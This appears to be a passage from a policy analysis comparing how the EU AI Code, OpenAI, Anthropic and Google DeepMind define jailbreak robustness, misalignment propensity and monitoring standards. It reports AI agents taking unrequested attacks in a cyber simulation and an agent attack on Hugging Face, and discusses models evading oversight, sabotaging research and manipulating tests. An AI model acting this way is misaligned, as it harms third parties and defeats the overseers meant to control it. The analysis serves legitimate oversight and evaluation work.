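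Measure 4.1 is harder to interpret. When a tier is defined by capability, testers should try to bring out the model's best performance, because the tier concerns the most the model can do. But a tier that includes a propensity concerns how often the model does something, and the Code does not specify the inputs over which to count. The wording therefore seems to allow a signatory to measure such a tier on either the average-case or the adversarial reading.

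Suppose a signatory sets a tier at serious unauthorised actions in 1% of tasks. When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the rate of serious flags was 0.063%, about a sixteenth of that limit. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercise, Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, 29 times the limit. The comparison is only illustrative, because the two tests counted different behaviour and AISI had the cyber classifiers switched off. But a signatory could argue that the replay matches expected use, while a regulator could argue that the simulation is a serious attempt at elicitation.

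The structure of Appendix 1.3 favours the average-case reading. It lists a model's tendencies separately from its vulnerability to attack, so a propensity is presumably what the model does when nobody is attacking it. But Appendix 3.2 calls for strong elicitation, and testers who sample only typical tasks will miss what the model does in a hard situation. The best interpretation is probably that signatories should produce both figures, but the Code does not specify which one they should compare with the tier.

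The EU's AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to make companies apply the Code consistently. It could settle the question by asking each company which inputs its propensity tiers cover. Until somebody asks, two signatories could adopt identically worded tiers, test equally good models and reach opposite conclusions.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

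In biology and chemistry, a model is rated High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is a strength because the baseline doesn't rise each time a rival releases a better model.

To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI's testers try to approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". They use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, they may also fine-tune it, as an attacker could. This is the adversarial reading applied to capability, since the testers assume that the attacker has already bypassed the safeguards. OpenAI regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because attackers may later find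 better techniques.

Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For each plausible known route to harm through a malicious user, OpenAI must support at least one of three claims: that users can't get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access won't misuse it. The first claim is worded as an absolute, that users "cannot elicit the capability". Taken literally, this means $R_{\max}$ is zero, which no amount of testing could establish.

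OpenAI's examples of evidence for that claim mix the two readings. Red teaming that identifies "success per resources" measures the adversarial rate $R_{\text{adv}}(A, b)$. The frequency of jailbreaks in past deployments, judged from monitoring and user reports, is an average over traffic and leaves out any jailbreak that nobody noticed. OpenAI also lists benchmarks, which average over a set of prompts, and public bounties, in which attackers choose how long to try. The framework offers all of these as illustrations and doesn't rank them, so a reassuring benchmark score could count as much as an expert attack.

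In the 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped rerunning the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, a check it now calls "flawed". The likely flaw is that a model which refuses the test questions gets a low score and looks incapable, although somebody with a jailbreak might get full answers. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately and sets an "efficacy threshold" for it. Outsiders would need those thresholds to check a release, but the framework doesn't contain them, and OpenAI may summarise or redact what it publishes about its safeguards.

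OpenAI has even more choice under the rules for a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own. It can argue that the model lacks the ability to act alone, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, that oversight would catch it, or that it lacks access to the tools it would need. The evidence that the model follows instructions is "large scale usage or testing in realistic settings", which is the average-case reading. To test its values, red-teamers look for situations and requests that make it misbehave. To test oversight, they may train "an arbitrarily adversarial agent" and see whether the monitors catch its harmful actions, which is about as demanding as a test of monitoring can be. OpenAI needs only one of these arguments for each route to harm, so its choice of argument also determines the reading.

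OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, has to be "confident" that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. This requirement includes no number for how often attackers may succeed or how sure the group has to be, so an outsider knows neither.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices fit the EU Code and a Californian law on frontier AI, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The new document covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed the closely related category of persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier because it did not fit the definition of severe harm.

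### The model that reached the Critical level first

The 2025 framework does not yet specify safeguards for Critical capabilities. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified them, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching these thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, attributes the urgency to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

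Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. It made the judgement under the existing framework, in a post that also described the safeguards such capabilities require. OpenAI had paused some training in the meantime and kept a significant amount of research on hold, so the framework did have some effect. But the company was specifying its standard at about the same time as it decided whether Astra met it. The pressure to release would have had less influence on a standard written in advance.

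OpenAI was still developing its approach that autumn. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposes structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement-learning run continues, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides safeguards by stage. During research, models stay in sealed test environments. OpenAI tests their alignment and monitors them closely once its staff use them. After release, it protects against both misuse and misalignment.

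### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4, from July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stricter standards are in the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

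Anthropic's capability thresholds for weapons resemble OpenAI's. One concerns models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers novel weapons and is met if a well-resourced team could do with the model what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic compares this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so its baseline for this threshold is also fixed.

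The recommended safeguards are adversarial, and Anthropic says more than OpenAI does about who the attackers are.

| What the model can do | Attackers to defend against | Recommended standard for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Help make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Safeguards "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking" |
| Replace scarce experts in making novel ones | Threat actors in general, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | Attackers "unlikely to reliably jailbreak models" |
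| Automate research in key fields | Any user, including teams backed by leading states | The same, with separate controls on malicious employees |

The words "reliably" and "sustainably" exclude an attacker who gets one lucky answer. They suggest a measure such as success on every attempt, or how long a universal jailbreak works before the developer closes it. Such a measure suits a threat that requires many answers, such as building a weapon, but would suit a fast cyberattack less well. The standard still doesn't specify how much time or what resources the attacker has. If a small team needs a month to find a jailbreak and can then use it for a year, an assessor could decide that the safeguards failed or that they succeeded, depending on how the assessor interprets "difficult".

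For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", an earlier set of filters. This comparison is easier to test than "robust" alone, provided that the same attackers get the same budget against both sets. Otherwise, better attackers could make improved filters look weaker than the old ones. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for known weapons but won't guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

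Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies when an organisation relies heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge. The developer should then make a strong argument that the systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. One type of evidence Anthropic suggests is that the models "lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users".

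That phrase doesn't specify an input distribution. It could be a worst-case claim that the model would never do these things in any circumstances, which no developer could prove. It could also be an average-case claim that the model rarely does them in the settings where Anthropic uses it. One successful act of sabotage might be enough to cause the harm, which is a reason for a stricter standard than an ordinary average.

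The case Anthropic recommends combines evidence about propensity with limits on what the models can access, code review, internal monitoring, and tests showing that a model cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed. When the risk first becomes plausible, the case may rest mainly on that inability. Later, when models do much of the research behind the risk assessment, Anthropic wants analysts to consider that a model may have manipulated the evidence. An average over test runs would then have little value, since the model being measured could have influenced the sample.

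### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has much the same structure. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One level covers a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help with weapons of mass destruction to add to expected harm on a severe scale. This capability threshold describes the attacker's resources in broad terms and depends on expected harm, so it takes the adversarial reading, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do.

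Google DeepMind relies on a safety case to assess safeguards, and an internal body must accept it before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels. A convincing case about misuse would need adversarial evidence. The framework sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so the people who write and review the case decide both which reading to use and what limit to apply.

Google DeepMind's framework approaches misalignment by starting from a model's ability rather than its propensity. The test is whether the model is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at evading oversight, that Google DeepMind could no longer rule out the model seriously undermining human control. This postpones the choice between readings, because a model that cannot evade oversight will not do so on any input. Once a model has the ability, the developer needs a claim about how the model behaves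 or how well the monitoring works, and has to choose a reading.

### Four recurring gaps

The same omissions appear in several of these documents, and each has a counterpart in the test results described earlier.

| Quoted wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors" (OpenAI) | The tasks over which to count the indications |
| "robust to jailbreaks that would circumvent those refusals" (OpenAI) | The attacker's skill, access and budget |
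| "full capability" for the threshold, "private and public jailbreak benchmarks" for the safeguards (OpenAI) | Whether both tests assume the same attacker |
| "success per resources" for misuse, "testing in realistic settings" for following instructions (OpenAI) | Whether anyone must search for situations in which the model misbehaves |

All four examples come from OpenAI mainly because its framework describes its evidence in the most detail. Anthropic's "lack the propensity" and a propensity tier under the EU Code have the same gap as "sufficiently minimal indications". Measure 5.1 of the Code and Anthropic's comparison with its earlier filters both do not specify the attack budget. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries showed that setting a number is not enough to fix these gaps.

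The mismatch between capability and safeguard tests is the easiest to overlook, because each test can be sound on its own. Suppose experts find that a model without refusals could guide a novice through most of the steps towards a weapon, and a benchmark then shows that the released model refuses 99% of harmful requests. The capability result applies to an attacker who has defeated the refusals, while the benchmark result applies to one who tries each prompt once and gives up. The released model might still offer a persistent attacker almost as much help as the model without refusals, so the 99% refusal rate doesn't show that the safeguards have removed 99% of the danger. To estimate what the safeguards achieve, testers would have to give the same attacker both versions of the model.

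A better argument for treating misuse and misalignment differently is that hard situations, unlike jailbreaks, mostly arise by chance. This assumes that the model behaves in tests much as it does in use. Anthropic declines to give guarantees about misalignment because the technology may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". To the extent that a model can manipulate testing, its test results are not a representative sample of its behavior, and the adversarial reading becomes appropriate for the model's own conduct too. OpenAI already applies that reading to the monitors by testing them with an adversarial agent.

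### The case for flexible wording

Developers have some good reasons to avoid precise standards, because testing methods change quickly and a fixed number can remain in a policy after the science behind it is outdated. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to leave a sixfold buffer between current models and the next capability threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these with general requirements, including one to match the effort potential adversaries would make. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be.

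The newer wording is closer to the adversarial reading, because what an attacker spends doesn't depend on what the developer spent on training. It is also harder to check, because auditors might reasonably disagree about how much effort an adversary would make, whereas they could have got the 1% figure from the company's records.

Another reason is secrecy, since a detailed account of a filter's weak points would help the people it is meant to stop. Anthropic reserves the right to redact its published risk reports for public safety, among other reasons. The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding how an attack works and which requests get through, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the attacker's skill, the time allowed and the result. The UK AI Security Institute publishes how long its experts took to break a system without describing the jailbreak. Publishing the time does help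 attackers judge roughly how long to persist, but a determined group could learn much the same by trying.

Developers also argue that a release decision should draw on all the evidence. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, taking into account how reliable each test was. Anthropic adds that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious. Several results described earlier support this view and indicate that releasing every model with a good enough score would have been a mistake. For example, jailbreak templates made Grok 4.1 less likely to answer harmful requests, and a judge mistook one model's safe replies for harmful ones.

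This is a strong argument against treating a pass as sufficient for release, but a weaker one against treating a failure as sufficient to block release. A developer can commit in advance not to release a model that fails a particular test and still hold back a model that passes every test. If the test later turns out to be faulty, the developer can say so publicly and replace it. The commitment would sometimes delay a safe model, but that is a smaller error than releasing a dangerous one when the possible harm is catastrophic.

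Critics of flexible wording usually object that nobody can check it. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the 2025 framework's clearer structure but complains that the sections on safeguards generally omit the level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic partly concedes the point in its own policy, acknowledging that flexibility creates a problem because developers may have very different views of what counts as a good risk assessment.

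In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded in its policy change log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To compensate, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage. The report gave outsiders more reasoning to examine but did not specify a result that would have changed the decision.

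The same page shows how specific wording makes lapses identifiable. In reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It considered the effect on safety minimal and decided that the policy should be more flexible. That may have been right, since a three-day delay hardly matters. But Anthropic could identify these lapses only because the policy stated an interval and a buffer. If the policy had merely required timely tests with an appropriate margin, the reviewers would have had no definite standard to check the record against.

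Precise wording also lets readers correct a standard. In version 3.0, Anthropic set a threshold at AI that doubled the rate of progress, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the growth of AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the growth of capabilities. Anthropic revised the threshold again in July 2026, after further discussion, and admits that the idea has been hard to define. The revisions show that a precise definition can be wrong at first, but that a company can improve it in public within months. Anthropic could clarify "reliably jailbreak" in the same way.

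Vague standards also weaken commitments that depend on what other developers do. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but promises to announce the change and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. Anthropic promises that if all its competitors with highly capable models can show strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own models until it does. Both commitments require the company to compare its safeguards with other developers'. If one developer reports expert hours against a named type of attacker and another reports a refusal rate on its own prompts, no one could tell which safeguards are stronger.

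A developer could keep the details confidential and still let outsiders check them. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers with no financial interest in the company see the risk report with almost nothing removed, then publish their view of its reasoning and of whether the redactions were justified. The policy requires this review only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times.

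Reviewers with that access could judge whether the red team had enough skill and time, without revealing what it found. They could also say whether they were persuaded that attackers were "unlikely to reliably jailbreak models". But they could not tell whether the model had met the standard, because Anthropic has not stated how unlikely a jailbreak has to be or how long attackers may try.
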